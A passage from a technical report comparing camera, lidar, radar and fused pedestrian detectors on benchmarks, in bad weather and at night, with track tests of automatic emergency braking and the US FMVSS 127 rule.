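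Many low pedestrian scores reflect imprecise boxes as well as misses. *Winning Solution to UrbanTwin Sim2Real LiDAR Challenge 2026 (V2X-Real Track)* (2026) describes a roadside lidar detector with an average precision (AP) of 45 for pedestrians and 76 for vehicles. About a third of its pedestrian boxes were close to the label but too imprecise to reach an intersection over union (IoU) of 0.5. To improve the score, the team added resized and shifted copies of each box, which does not help the detector find more people. Some of the imprecision is in the labels. In *Fixing the Twin, Not the Detector* (2026), also on roadside lidar, the pedestrian score in full 3D was only 73% of the score with boxes viewed from above. The detector's boxes followed the ground closely, while the labels varied in height.

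nuScenes is more forgiving. *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) explains that it requires only that the centres of the two boxes lie within a set distance of each other, and averages the results for 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 m. If a camera-only detector places every pedestrian 1.2 m too far away, it can earn half the credit on nuScenes but none under Waymo's overlap rule. Scores from different datasets therefore can't be compared directly.

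### How close cameras have come to lidar

The table gives mAP on the nuScenes validation scenes. The PETRv2 and Foundation4D scores are from NVIDIA's *Foundation4D* (2026), and the others are from Cao and colleagues.

| Detector | Sensors | mAP, all ten types of object |
|---|---|---|
| PETRv2 | Cameras | 42.1 |
| StreamPETR | Cameras | 55.0 |
| Foundation4D | Cameras | 60.9 |
| TransFusion-L | Lidar | 65.5 |
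| BEVFusion | Cameras and lidar | 68.5 |
| GAFusion | Cameras and lidar | 72.1 |

Camera-only detectors have closed about four-fifths of the gap between the older PETRv2 and this lidar detector. The lidar detector dates from 2022, so a newer one might widen the gap again. Camera-only detectors remain 11 points behind the best fused detector in the table.

Foundation4D also processes eight frames at a time, half a second apart, and can use later frames to locate objects in earlier ones, an advantage it would not have in a moving car. Another camera-only detector, *CAM3DNet* (2026), scored in the high fifties too, with 57.1 on the separate nuScenes test scenes.

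These scores cover all types of object. For pedestrians alone, the lidar detector in Cao and colleagues' comparison led the camera detector by only 7 percentage points, against 14 for cars. One likely reason is that a person returns far fewer lidar points than a car does.

Better camera software also found more of the pedestrians that lidar missed. The share of pedestrians found only by the camera was 6.4% with the weakest of three camera detectors and 13.7% with the strongest. Cao and colleagues saw a similar pattern on the other datasets they tested, where that share was 11.2% on KITTI and 14.8% on Waymo.

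Distance affects detection more than the averages show. The next table, calculated from Cao and colleagues' results, gives the share of all labelled objects each detector found.

| Distance | Camera detector | Lidar detector | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 m | 81.3% | 84.4% | 94.8% |
| 10–30 m | 57.5% | 69.0% | 80.3% |
| 30–50 m | 37.9% | 57.1% | 64.8% |
| Over 50 m | 22.9% | 37.9% | 41.7% |

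The camera detector found 96% as many objects as the lidar detector within 10 m, but 66% as many at 30–50 m. A car can stop within 26 m at 25 mph but may need 50 m at 40 mph, so it must detect objects from farther away on faster roads, and cameras come closer to matching lidar at city speeds.

Part of the difference at long range comes from the overlap test, because a camera's distance errors grow with range. Lidar led the camera by an average of 7 points in front of the car and by 20 behind it. Cao and colleagues suggest that the rear camera's wider lens caused the larger gap.

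The newest camera-only systems may do better at long range. Foundation4D's error in estimated depth was 2% lower within 10 m and 8% lower beyond 60 m than that of an earlier design that NVIDIA retrained on the same data. These gains are modest and cover whole images, not just pedestrians.

### When fusion adds little

On the Waymo dataset, fused detectors are only slightly ahead of the best lidar-only ones. *STELLAR* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a large detector that Waymo trained on 50 million driving examples. The table compares its pedestrian AP on the validation scenes with that of two lidar-only detectors. The easier set contains pedestrians with more than five lidar points, except those that annotators marked as hard. The full set adds the marked cases and pedestrians with one to five points.

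| Detector | Sensors | Easier pedestrians | Full set |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | Lidar | 70.6 | 62.8 |
| SAFDNet | Lidar | 86.8 | 80.1 |
| STELLAR | Lidar, cameras and a surface map | 87.5 | 81.4 |

Waymo scores camera-only detectors with a separate measure that tolerates errors in distance, so they don't belong in this table.

In a direct test of the sensors, adding cameras to a smaller version of STELLAR raised its overall score from 74.9 to 75.7, and adding the map raised it to 76.1. The size of the network made far more difference. A version with 25 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) scored 46.2 on pedestrians, while one with 483 million scored 75.1. These scores also depend on whether the detector got each object's heading right.

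The test may understate how much cameras add, because it includes only pedestrians with at least one lidar point and leaves out those whom only a camera could detect. The experiment also added cameras to a lidar system, so it doesn't show how much a camera-only system would gain from lidar.

Whether adding a camera improves a lidar detector's score can also depend on the overlap threshold. *PALIN* (2026) added a near-infrared camera to a lidar detector and compared three ways of combining them. At an overlap of 0.5, the lidar detector scored 55.7 on pedestrians and the fused versions scored 51.2 to 56.8. At 0.25, the lidar detector scored 66.8 and the fused versions scored 71.0 to 75.0. This may be because the camera helped find people but did little to locate them precisely. The looser threshold is probably more relevant to deciding whether a car should brake.

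Fusion can also perform worse than a camera alone. Sigama, Guo and colleagues, in *Camera-Lidar Fusion for Road Detection*, trained networks to mark the road surface in clear-weather recordings. The camera-only network had the highest average overlap, 0.96, and the fewest false positives. Late fusion did better on the most difficult sequence but needed twice the computing resources, and a more complex fusion design did poorly. A road surface is large and easy to see in good weather, so these results are weak evidence about pedestrian detection.

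### Rain, fog and snow

K-Radar is the best test here of whether radar helps in bad weather, but most of its results are for cars. The table gives 3D AP from *DinoRADE* (Leitgeb, Puchleitner and colleagues, 2026) for ordinary passenger cars, labelled "sedans" in the dataset.

| Weather | Lidar (Voxel-RCNN) | Lidar and camera (MixedFusion) | Radar (RADE-Net) | Radar and camera (DinoRADE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
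| Normal | 81.8 | 84.5 | 66.3 | 72.8 |
| Fog | 48.8 | 53.3 | 82.1 | 69.7 |
| Rain | 47.1 | 55.3 | 57.2 | 68.4 |
| Heavy snow | 37.2 | 44.9 | 68.9 | 65.0 |
| All conditions | 46.4 | 55.1 | 66.7 | 70.8 |

Lidar leads in normal weather, and radar leads by a wide margin in fog and heavy snow. Radar scores higher in fog than in normal weather, but *RADE-Net* (2026) notes that the labelled objects and their distances differ between conditions, so the higher score doesn't mean that fog helps radar. For the same reason, comparing sensors in the same weather is more reliable than comparing one sensor's scores in different weather.

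Radar does much worse on pedestrians. Across all conditions, the radar-only detector scored 5.4 on pedestrians, while DinoRADE, which combines radar with a camera, scored 33.0. The camera probably accounts for much of that improvement, since it supplies the shape information that radar lacks. But Leitgeb and colleagues also changed the training to suit small objects, so the comparison doesn't isolate the camera's effect.

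The pedestrian results for each kind of weather are almost unusable. DinoRADE scored 51.0 in fog, 29.9 in sleet, 1.0 in normal weather and 0 in rain. Pedestrians made up 24% of the labelled objects in the training data for fog and 28% for sleet, but only 1.6% for normal weather and 0% for rain. The normal scenes were also more complicated, and the detector sometimes mistook a person standing on a scooter for a pedestrian. The snow and overcast test scenes contained no pedestrians. K-Radar therefore can't show how well any of these sensors detects people in rain or snow.

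Some of the errors are in the labels, too. Leitgeb and colleagues found that some of the false alarms counted in the test were real parked or oncoming vehicles that no one had labelled. They also estimate that weather fully blocked the camera in 4,900 frames and heavily blocked it in another 4,800.

### Fusion that discounts a blocked camera

A blocked camera can make a fused detector worse than one without a camera. Park and colleagues measured this in 2026 and tested a remedy. They added a camera to each of two existing detectors, L4DR and 3D-LRF, which combine lidar and 4D radar.

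Reliability-aware fusion estimates how useful each part of the image is. People first labelled whole images as clear, partly blocked or fully blocked. During training, the software compared what the lidar and radar recorded at each location with the corresponding part of the image. It learned to associate clear images with a close match and fully blocked images with a poor one. In partly blocked images, the quality of the match then indicated which regions were usable. To allow for small calibration errors, the software searched a window of 5 by 5 positions for the best match.

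A small network learned to predict this reliability, R, from the camera data alone. The detector multiplies the camera features at each position by 0.2 + 0.8R, so features keep a fifth of their normal strength where R is zero. The original lidar and radar networks are unchanged.

The table gives AP for sedans viewed from above. "Plain fusion" means that the whole system was trained together without reliability estimates.

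| Detector | Clear image | Partly blocked | Fully blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| L4DR, lidar and radar only | 77.0 | 78.4 | 59.0 |
| L4DR, camera added by plain fusion | 81.5 | 77.5 | 55.6 |
| L4DR, camera added with reliability | 80.4 | 82.1 | 59.0 |
| 3D-LRF, lidar and radar only | 68.8 | 73.0 | 38.8 |
| 3D-LRF, camera added by plain fusion | 69.8 | 68.8 | 25.4 |
| 3D-LRF, camera added with reliability | 72.2 | 74.5 | 38.4 |

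Plain fusion improved both detectors when camera images were clear but made them worse when weather blocked the camera. With the reliability estimates, a fully blocked camera did almost no harm, and a partly blocked one became useful. Across all test scenes, the score rose from 77.5 to 82.0 for L4DR and from 64.5 to 71.0 for 3D-LRF.

These results support part of Musk's objection, because disagreement between sensors can make a system worse, and training on the final detections alone did not teach the software to handle it. When Park and colleagues let L4DR learn the reliability weights that way, it scored 76.4, below the 77.5 it scored without a camera. But the unreliable sensor here was the camera, and training the system to recognize bad image regions fixed most of the problem. Removing the other sensors would have left the system with only the blocked image.

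Adding lidar to CRN, a detector that uses a camera and radar, raised its score in this test from 41.5 to 66.4. All of these figures are for cars. Detection of pedestrians may improve less because they return weaker echoes.

Cao and colleagues' reliability layer, which accounts for distance and direction but not weather, had smaller effects. It raised the mAP of four camera–lidar detectors by 0.1 to 1.3 points, with the smallest gain for the detector that already adjusted its weights the most.

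Detectors are also less accurate in weather they haven't been trained on. Li, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Weather Robust 3D Detection via Dual-Critic Diffusion Alignment*, trained lidar–radar detectors on K-Radar's normal, rainy and sleety scenes and tested them in other conditions. Existing detectors were consistently less accurate than when trained on every kind of weather. In heavy snow, L4DR scored 31.7. Using radar to restore the damaged lidar data raised the score to 35.9, which is still poor. Detectors therefore still need bad-weather training data, even with a second sensor that works in bad weather.

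### Occlusion, crowds and night

Occlusion sharply reduces detection even in good light, as the Caltech results showed. 3D datasets also record occlusion, but often combine it with other difficulties. For example, KITTI's "hard" category depends on a person's height in the image, how much of the person another object hides, and how much falls outside the frame, according to *TriBand-BEV* (2026). A detector's score on this category can't show which of the three caused a miss.

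Detectors can also miss people in crowds. Many detectors produce several boxes for each person and then delete boxes that overlap too much. If one pedestrian stands partly behind another, the software may delete the second person's box as a duplicate. Accurate distances from lidar or stereo cameras can help separate the two people, because they stand at different places on the ground. Radar often can't separate them because their echoes merge.

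The most serious gap in these results is performance at night. Most pedestrian deaths happen in the dark, but the main nuScenes and Waymo scores combine day and night. Cao and colleagues did not separate day from night either. They point out that a label for a whole scene can't explain why a camera found one person in it and missed another, and that no dataset records how well lit each person is.

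*Radar and video*, a 2021 paper from the Belgian research institute imec, measured how long systems took to start tracking pedestrians and cyclists who had been hidden from view in crowded scenes at twilight or night. The benefit of radar depended heavily on how the system used it. A camera-only system took 725 ms, and late fusion with radar took 696 ms. A design in which a strong radar echo lowered the camera's detection threshold took 411 ms. That is 314 ms less than the camera-only system, and a car at 40 mph travels 5.6 m in that time.

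The same researchers also trained software to compress high-dynamic-range images while keeping the details that matter for detecting people. With this software, 30% fewer pedestrians went undetected than with a standard camera. In one example, a pedestrian beside bright headlights became visible once the software stopped preserving detail in the headlights.

### New cities and new cameras

A detector can score well partly because it has seen the same streets in training. When TriBand-BEV's developers split KITTI's frames so that training and test frames could come from the same drive, their detector's score for easy cars, viewed from above, rose above 98. They considered that score unrealistic because the detector could memorize parts of the scene, and they used separate drives for their main tests.

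Even recordings from separate drives usually share a city, a set of sensors and a labelling method. A new camera may have a different lens, height or resolution, which changes how large a pedestrian appears at a given distance. A new lidar may have more or fewer beams. The Caltech detector described earlier did far worse when trained only on European streets.

Training on varied data reduces the problem. GeoUP, a camera-only detector that NVIDIA used for comparison, scored 56.5 on nuScenes after training on nuScenes alone and 59.2 after training on five datasets. Waymo found a larger effect with the smaller STELLAR model. The model's overall score was 66.8 after training only on the public Waymo dataset. Training first on millions of the company's other recordings raised the score to 71.5, and adding 600,000 human-labeled examples raised it to 75.7.

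These detectors still received extra training on the target dataset before the test. Training on nuScenes also adjusted all of Foundation4D's weights. The scores therefore show how well a company can adapt a detector to a new place, not how well the detector would work there without extra training.

### Children and skin tone

An overall score can also hide differences between groups of pedestrians. In *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2024), Xinyue Li, Zhenpeng Chen and colleagues ran eight camera-based detectors on street images labeled by age, gender and skin tone. The detectors missed children about 20 percentage points more often than adults. A 2023 version of the study also reported that detection was about 7.5 points worse for people with dark skin than for people with light skin, and that the difference grew in dim, low-contrast images.

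These detectors are old, and the results may not hold for current cars, but the difference for children has an obvious physical cause. A child 1.2 m tall and 0.35 m wide covers half the area of the adult in the earlier examples. At 50 m, the child covers about 670 camera pixels instead of 1,360 and returns 28 lidar points instead of 56. Adding lidar would give the car more information about the child, but the child's small size would still be a disadvantage. nuScenes labels children separately but merges them with adults in its detection test, so the standard score doesn't show the difference.

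Skin tone should affect detection less with lidar than with cameras, because lidar doesn't record color and clothing covers most of the body it detects. Only a test with labels for skin tone could confirm this.

### Deliberate interference

Someone could also try to make a car miss a pedestrian by interfering with its sensors. In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested five systems that combine cameras and radar, two for detecting objects and three for estimating depth. They simulated interference by altering either the front camera's images or the radar data in nuScenes recordings, but never both.

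Strong blur reduced the mAP of both object detectors by about a quarter, from 47.3 to 35.3 for CRN and from 36.3 to 27.2 for RADIANT. Most of the strongest camera alterations left CRN at about 35, which may be its score when the front camera is useless but the other cameras still work. The depth systems degraded more. In the worst case, strong motion blur made the average error five times larger.

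Altering the radar data had much less effect. Removing 70% of the radar points lowered CRN's mAP from 57.5 to 55.9 and RADIANT's from 38.0 to 37.0. The starting scores differ from those in the camera tests, so only the changes are comparable. Zhou and colleagues explain that both detectors rely mainly on the camera and filter or discount radar points that don't match it.

That makes the systems resistant to false radar data, but it also keeps radar from taking over when the camera fails. The redundancy calculation required a second sensor that could detect a pedestrian by itself, whereas radar in these two detectors mostly refines what the camera has already found. The radars on nuScenes cars also produce sparse data, so a detector built around imaging radar might work better when the camera fails.

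The study is evidence that these designs depend heavily on their cameras. It did not compare fusion with cameras alone, so it is not evidence that removing the radar would make them safer. It also did not test pedestrians separately. Dust or dirt on a lens can cause blur similar to some of what the study simulated, so the weakness matters even if nobody attacks the car.

An attacker can also target lidar by sending it false laser signals, a technique called spoofing. *ATLAS* (2026), a benchmark for lidar detectors under attack, cites 2025 research on spoofing against vehicles at high speed and long distance. Radio transmitters can similarly create false radar echoes. A car with several sensors gives an attacker more targets, but it can also check whether the sensors' readings match, provided its software doesn't rely on one sensor alone.

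### Why a better score may not mean earlier braking

Most detection scores treat each frame separately. Suppose ten pedestrians each appear in ten frames, and a detector misses 10 of the 100 labelled appearances. It finds 90% of them whether it misses each person once, which would hardly matter, or misses one person in all ten frames, which could be fatal.

Labeling methods can also favor lidar. nuScenes leaves out objects that returned no lidar or radar signal, and Waymo's test counts only objects with at least one lidar point. A pedestrian in a black coat who is clear in the camera image but returns no echo may therefore not count. Waymo also labeled most of STELLAR's training data using software with access to lidar. These choices make 3D positions more accurate but hide some of the cases where a camera would be most useful.

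The tests also leave out pedestrians beyond a set distance. The nuScenes test includes only those within 40 m, which is less than the distance a car at 40 mph may need to stop. The Waymo test extends to 75 m, which is just enough for a car at 65 mph to stop if it responds quickly.

The scores also don't measure computing time. *MambaFusion* (2026), a camera–lidar detector, also processes a flipped copy of each scene and merges the results, which can improve accuracy but adds computation. DinoRADE took 190 ms per frame on a data-center graphics card, although its developers had not optimized it for speed. Park and colleagues' best L4DR system took 239 ms per frame, during which a car at 40 mph travels 4.3 m. The version with only lidar and radar took 187 ms. For a pedestrian stepping out close to the car, that extra delay could cancel some of the benefit of a better detection score.

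## Track tests of pedestrian braking in production cars

Track tests measure whether a production car stops for a pedestrian, whereas tests on recorded scenes measure only whether a detector finds one. A tester drives the car toward a dummy and records whether the automatic emergency braking (AEB) stops it in time. The result depends on the headlights, the sensors, the computing delay, the decision to brake and the brakes themselves, so it is a better guide than a detector's score to whether the car would stop for a pedestrian. But when a car hits the dummy, it is often hard to tell which of those parts failed. The tests also cover only last-moment braking.

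### How a test run works

*Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025), by AAA, a federation of US motoring clubs, describes a typical run. The car approaches at 40 km/h (25 mph) while an adult dummy, 1.8 m tall with moving limbs, crosses its path on a low robotic platform. The dummy starts 4 m to the side of the center of the car's path and moves at 5 km/h, timed so that the middle of the bumper will hit it if the car doesn't slow down. The driver keeps a steady speed until the car gives a warning, then lifts off the accelerator within half a second but doesn't brake or steer.

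These figures imply that the dummy begins to move about 3.6 seconds before the impact, when the car is 40 m away. Braking from 40 km/h takes about 9 m, so the system has nearly 3 seconds to detect the dummy and start braking. That is much more time than it would have if a pedestrian stepped out from behind a van.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a nonprofit funded by car insurers, uses more scenarios. IIHS's *P-AEB Test Protocol* (2019) specifies an adult who crosses the road, a child who crosses from behind an obstruction, and an adult who stands in the lane facing away from the car, representing someone walking along the road. The car drives at 20 and 40 km/h in the crossing tests and at 40 and 60 km/h in the parallel test. Without braking, the car would hit the adult dummies a quarter of the way across its front, so the crossing adult has been in its path only briefly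 when it arrives. The scenarios use the codes of Euro NCAP, the European safety-rating program, which began testing pedestrian AEB in 2016 and added night tests in 2018.

AAA counts how often the car avoids the dummy. IIHS awards points for the average speed reduction, so a car that slows down but still hits the dummy gets some credit. IIHS's *Front crash prevention* specifies three runs at each speed, and night tests with both low and high beams. In the 37 mph parallel test, a car also earns points for a warning at least 2.1 seconds before the projected impact, when the car is still about 35 m away. In the experiment described earlier, people noticed a pedestrian in black clothing from about 31 m on average, so a car that earns those points on low beams does fairly well by human standards.

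### AAA's results by day and night

In 2019, AAA tested four cars at night, with low beams and no street lighting. None gave a warning or braked in any of the 16 runs. In 2025, AAA repeated the test with newer versions of the same models and added a dummy in high-visibility clothing (a fluorescent shirt and trousers with reflective material).

| Car | Avoided, day | Avoided, night | Avoided, night, high-visibility clothing | Distance when AEB began, day | Distance when AEB began, night |
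|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 Honda Accord | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 11–12 m | 6–10 m; no braking in two runs |
| 2025 Toyota Camry | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 12–13 m | 12–14 m |
| 2025 Chevrolet Malibu | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 9–12 m | 7–9 m; no braking in one run |
| 2025 Tesla Model 3 | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 | No AEB | 2–4 m |

The distances are for a dummy in ordinary clothing. Overall, the cars avoided the dummy in 12 of 20 night runs, up from none six years earlier, in 2019, but the Accord and the Malibu still hit it in most of their night runs.

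By day, the Accord and the Camry began braking at similar distances. At night, the Camry's timing hardly changed, while the Accord braked later or not at all. Both cars combine a forward camera with radar, so different sensor types don't explain the gap. The cause could be the camera's sensitivity, the headlights, the detector or the rule for combining camera and radar data, but AAA's test can't separate these factors.

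The results for the Model 3, which relies on cameras, show that a collision doesn't always mean the car failed to detect the pedestrian. In all five daytime runs with ordinary clothing, the car warned the driver when the dummy was 24–27 m away, so it had detected something, and all five runs would have counted as successes in a test of detection alone. But it never applied emergency braking. Once the driver lifted off the accelerator, regenerative braking slowed the car at up to 0.2 g, which isn't enough to stop from 40 km/h in that distance. In three runs the car missed the dummy by 14 to 22 cm, presumably because the dummy had just walked clear. In the other two it hit the dummy at about 26 km/h.

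At night the Model 3 gave its warnings about as early and did apply emergency braking, but only in the last 2–4 m. By then the car had slowed to about 30 km/h because the driver had lifted off the accelerator. If a distracted driver had ignored the warning, braking that late would not have stopped the car in time. However, the system might have braked earlier if the car hadn't already been slowing.

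In two of its night runs, the Malibu began braking 8.8 m and 8.9 m from the dummy. It hit the dummy at 35 km/h in the first and stopped short in the second. The difference must come from what happened after the system triggered the brakes.

### IIHS ratings and how they have changed

IIHS first rated pedestrian AEB in daylight, and its *New ratings address pedestrian crashes* (2019) gave 9 of 11 small SUVs one of the top two ratings, advanced or superior. The night ratings that followed in 2022 were much worse. Testers kept the light below 1 lux, similar to a full moon, and 12 cars earned only a basic rating or no credit, according to Design News' *IIHS Flunks Half the Class in Nighttime Collision Avoidance*. Only the Nissan Pathfinder avoided the dummy in both scenarios at every speed with both low and high beams, according to IIHS's *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian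 autobrake*. For cars that use cameras, which depend on headlights at night, the night ratings applied only to versions with the same headlights as the tested car.

In 2024, IIHS replaced its separate day and night ratings with a combined rating on a scale from poor to good. For 2026, it required a good rating for its highest award, Top Safety Pick+. Used Car News' *IIHS Reports Safety Awards* counted 45 models that had earned the award under the new rule. The 2022 and 2026 figures can't be compared exactly because the scales differ, but a good result in a test that includes darkness is no longer rare among passenger cars.

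Heavier vehicles do worse than lighter ones. IIHS (2026) published its first ratings of cargo vans and heavy-duty pickups in October, and many were marginal or poor. Two electric delivery vans, the Chevrolet BrightDrop 400 and the Rivian RCV-Delivery 500, earned good ratings for avoiding pedestrians.

The camera-only Tesla Model Y also does well. IIHS's *Two additional models garner Top Safety Pick+ awards* reports good ratings "across the board" for the version redesigned for 2026. This is fairly strong evidence that a car without lidar or radar can brake for an adult on a dark, dry road at the tested speeds. However, the parallel test's top speed is 37 mph, and IIHS doesn't test in glare, fog or rain, where the physical case for a second kind of sensor is stronger.

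### Reflective clothing and the sensors behind the results

The most informative track experiment varied what the dummy wore. In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2025) tested three small SUVs, a 2023 Honda CR-V, Mazda CX-5 and Subaru Forester, for IIHS. Each approached a crosswalk at 40 km/h while an adult dummy crossed from the near or far side of the road.

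The dummy wore black clothing, black clothing with a reflective running jacket, black clothing with 3 cm reflective strips on the limbs and joints, or white clothing. Light towers provided an average of 0, 10 or 20 lux in the crosswalk. The Federal Highway Administration recommends 20 lux. The researchers tested every combination of clothing and lighting with low beams. They also tested black clothing with high beams and no added light. They ran up to three trials per condition, but stopped after two if those had clearly succeeded or failed.

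The table gives the average reduction in speed before impact, where 100% means that the car avoided the dummy.

| Clothing and lighting | Honda CR-V | Mazda CX-5 | Subaru Forester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, low beams, 0 lux | 0% | 30% | 100% |
| Black, high beams, 0 lux | 40% | 68% | 100% |
| Black, low beams, 10 lux | Some reduction | 31% | 100% |
| Black, low beams, 20 lux | Some reduction | 84% | 100% |
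| White, low beams | Over 40% at 10 and 20 lux | 34% on average | 100% |
| Reflective jacket, low beams | 0% at every level | 53–62% | 100% |
| Reflective strips, low beams | 0% at every level | 0% at every level | 100% in all but one trial |
| Share of all trials with a collision | 84% of 55 | 88% of 59 | 2% of 53 |

The dummy's reflective strips followed the pattern that had helped people most in the roadside experiment described earlier. The Honda and the Mazda never slowed for the dummy wearing the strips, although both had slowed for the same dummy in plain black under some of the same lighting conditions.

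Two of the three cars combined a camera with radar. The third, the Forester, used a pair of cameras and no radar. MotorBiscuit's *Study Finds Pedestrian Detection Systems Ineffective at Night* notes that the 2019 Forester in an earlier IIHS test had no radar either. The Forester avoided the dummy in 52 of 53 trials, while the two cars with radar usually hit it.

This result is evidence against the way the Honda's and the Mazda's fused systems used their sensors, not against cameras. Clothing can't hide a walking adult from radar in the way it can from a camera's detector, yet radar did not prevent the failures in either car. One possible reason is that their software brakes for a pedestrian only when the camera has recognized one. If so, the radar was not the independent backup that the redundancy calculation requires. The experiment doesn't show that radar made the two cars worse, because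 the cars also differed in their cameras, headlights and software. Two cameras can measure the distance to a solid object without first recognizing it as a person, which might explain why the strips rarely affected the Forester, but Kidd and Spivey didn't test that.

The failures also look more like errors of recognition than of sensing, since the strips returned more light to the camera. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the detector may have registered bright segments instead of a complete human form. The camera could still have lost some data, because very bright strips can saturate pixels or cause the camera to shorten its exposure, which would make the black clothing between them look darker.

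Kidd and Spivey wondered whether reflective strips on fluorescent workwear would cause less trouble than strips on black. AAA's results with high-visibility clothing were mixed. At night, the Malibu and the Model 3 avoided the dummy more often when it wore such clothing, the Camry avoided it every time with or without the clothing, and the Accord dropped from two successes to none. Both Hondas therefore failed completely with reflective clothing in the dark. Road workers and emergency crews wear such clothing because they have to stand near traffic.

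Standard tests might not reveal this weakness. The CR-V had earned an advanced rating in the IIHS night test and the Forester had earned a superior one, according to AutoInformed's *High Visibility Clothing Thwarts Crash Avoidance Systems*. The dummies in those tests wear black shirts and blue trousers. Kidd and Spivey warn that testing with the same dummy every time may encourage carmakers to build detectors that work better on that dummy than on people, and they recommend varying its clothes.

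The exact percentages are uncertain because the tests used one car of each model and a few trials per condition. The models have also changed since then. IIHS's *Four more models take home Top Safety Pick+ awards* (2026) reports that the 2026 CX-5 won the award, so the car must have a good pedestrian rating. However, that rating doesn't show how it would respond to reflective strips.

### Comparisons with radar, lidar and thermal cameras

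IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes* describes tests of eight small SUVs on a covered track in full darkness. Their AEB systems used one camera, two cameras, a camera with radar, or radar alone. The radar-only Volkswagen Taos did as well in the dark as in daylight, according to MotorBiscuit. This is expected, since radar does not need visible light, but it does not show that the Taos outperformed the cars with cameras.

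A later study, *Pedestrian automatic emergency braking responses to a stationary or crossing adult mannequin* (Kidd, Riexinger and colleagues, 2024), found that systems responded later and slowed the car less at night with low beams than by day. With high beams, performance was close to the daytime level. Better headlights, or high beams that switch on automatically, may therefore restore much of the performance that cameras lose in the dark, and they cost less than another sensor. Automatic high beams don't help when oncoming traffic forces the car to use low beams.

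None of these experiments tested the same car with and without lidar or a thermal camera, the comparison that would best settle the question. The closest thing to it was a demonstration at the 2022 CES trade show, where the lidar maker Luminar compared a Lexus fitted with its lidar to a Tesla with cameras. The demonstration is weak evidence about what lidar adds, because the cars also had different software and brakes and Luminar had an interest in the result.

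Tech Briefs' *Add LiDAR to ADAS for Pedestrian Safety* predicts that lidar-based AEB would significantly improve performance in all lighting, and that tests by regulators and testing agencies would confirm this. A fair test would use the same car, brakes and headlights, train the software separately with and without lidar, and set both versions to the same false-alarm rate.

### The effect on real crashes

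Track tests use one dummy on an empty road, so they may not predict how well pedestrian AEB prevents crashes in traffic. An IIHS study of roughly 1,500 crashes compared cars with and without pedestrian AEB and found that it reduced the rate of pedestrian crashes by 27%.

CarComplaints' *Automatic Emergency Braking With Pedestrian Detection Tested* reports that pedestrian AEB reduced the chance of a crash by 32% in daylight and by 33% in artificially lit places at dawn, dusk or night. The study found no benefit on unlit roads at night.

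The study also found that the effect of pedestrian AEB varied with the speed limit, according to a summary by the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia (CHOP). The odds of a pedestrian crash were 32% lower with the system on roads with limits of 25 mph or less and 34% lower where the limit was 30 or 35 mph, but no lower where it was 50 mph or more. Many unlit roads are also fast roads, so the findings on lighting and speed may partly reflect the same crashes.

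These results are consistent with AAA's 2019 tests, in which no car responded at night without street lighting. They also suggest that pedestrian AEB prevented a smaller share of deaths than of crashes, since many pedestrians die on dark or fast roads. Braking that slows a car without preventing the crash could narrow that gap, because slower impacts are less often fatal.

The study doesn't compare sensor types, and it came out in 2022, so it covers cars older than those in AAA's second test. If the improvement on the track carries over to traffic, a similar study of current models should find some benefit on unlit roads.

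### The US rule, FMVSS 127

US law does not yet require automatic emergency braking (AEB), with or without pedestrian detection. In 2016, 20 carmakers pledged to fit AEB to nearly all their light vehicles, and IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that they have now done so. The pledge's braking requirement was easy to meet. A car could pass by slowing by 10 mph in one of two tests, for example, and neither test involved pedestrians.

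Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) 127, which NHTSA issued in 2024, is much stricter. It requires pedestrian AEB on new vehicles up to 10,000 pounds and tests it in daylight and in darkness. In the dark tests, which use both low and high beams, an adult dummy crosses the road, stands in the lane or walks along it. The car must avoid the dummy altogether and gets no credit for only slowing down. The system must also operate at up to 45 mph for pedestrians, according to *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026). The rule doesn't require particular sensors, so a carmaker could comply with cameras alone if they were good enough.

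Carmakers object that current technology can't meet the standard reliably, and that systems tuned to meet it would brake unexpectedly and cause rear-end collisions. This is the trade-off between misses and false alarms described earlier. NHTSA responded to petitions against the rule in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024). It clarified the requirements for warning signals and corrected an error in the test with a hidden pedestrian, but rejected the other requests. The carmakers' association then challenged the rule in court. According to Nelson Mullins' *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, that case was on hold in April 2026 while the government prepared changes.

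NHTSA proposed those changes on November 24, 2026. According to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, the proposal would move the deadline for major carmakers from September 2029 to September 2031, and for small manufacturers from 2030 to 2032. The public can comment for 60 days after the proposal is published, and the 2029 date stands until NHTSA adopts the proposal.

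NHTSA decided to extend the compliance deadline for its automatic emergency braking (AEB) rule because the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". In the agency's preliminary tests of 2025 models, AEB did not consistently avoid contact at high speed or in low light. The agency has asked for data on false alarms and the risks of unexpected braking. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls the delay unnecessary and hard to reconcile with the government's efforts to deploy autonomous vehicles faster, since those vehicles also depend on automatic braking.

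At carmakers' request, NHTSA has also postponed a milder incentive, the addition of pedestrian AEB to its consumer ratings program, from the 2026 model year to 2027 (Shepardson, 2025, Reuters).

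## Investigations of crashes with pedestrians

After a crash, investigators can often recover each sensor's data and compare it with what the software did, which a track test rarely allows. This helps show whether the sensors missed the pedestrian or the software misjudged what they detected. In the four cases below, the Uber, Cruise and Waymo cars had lidar, while the Tesla relied on cameras.

### Uber in Tempe, 2018

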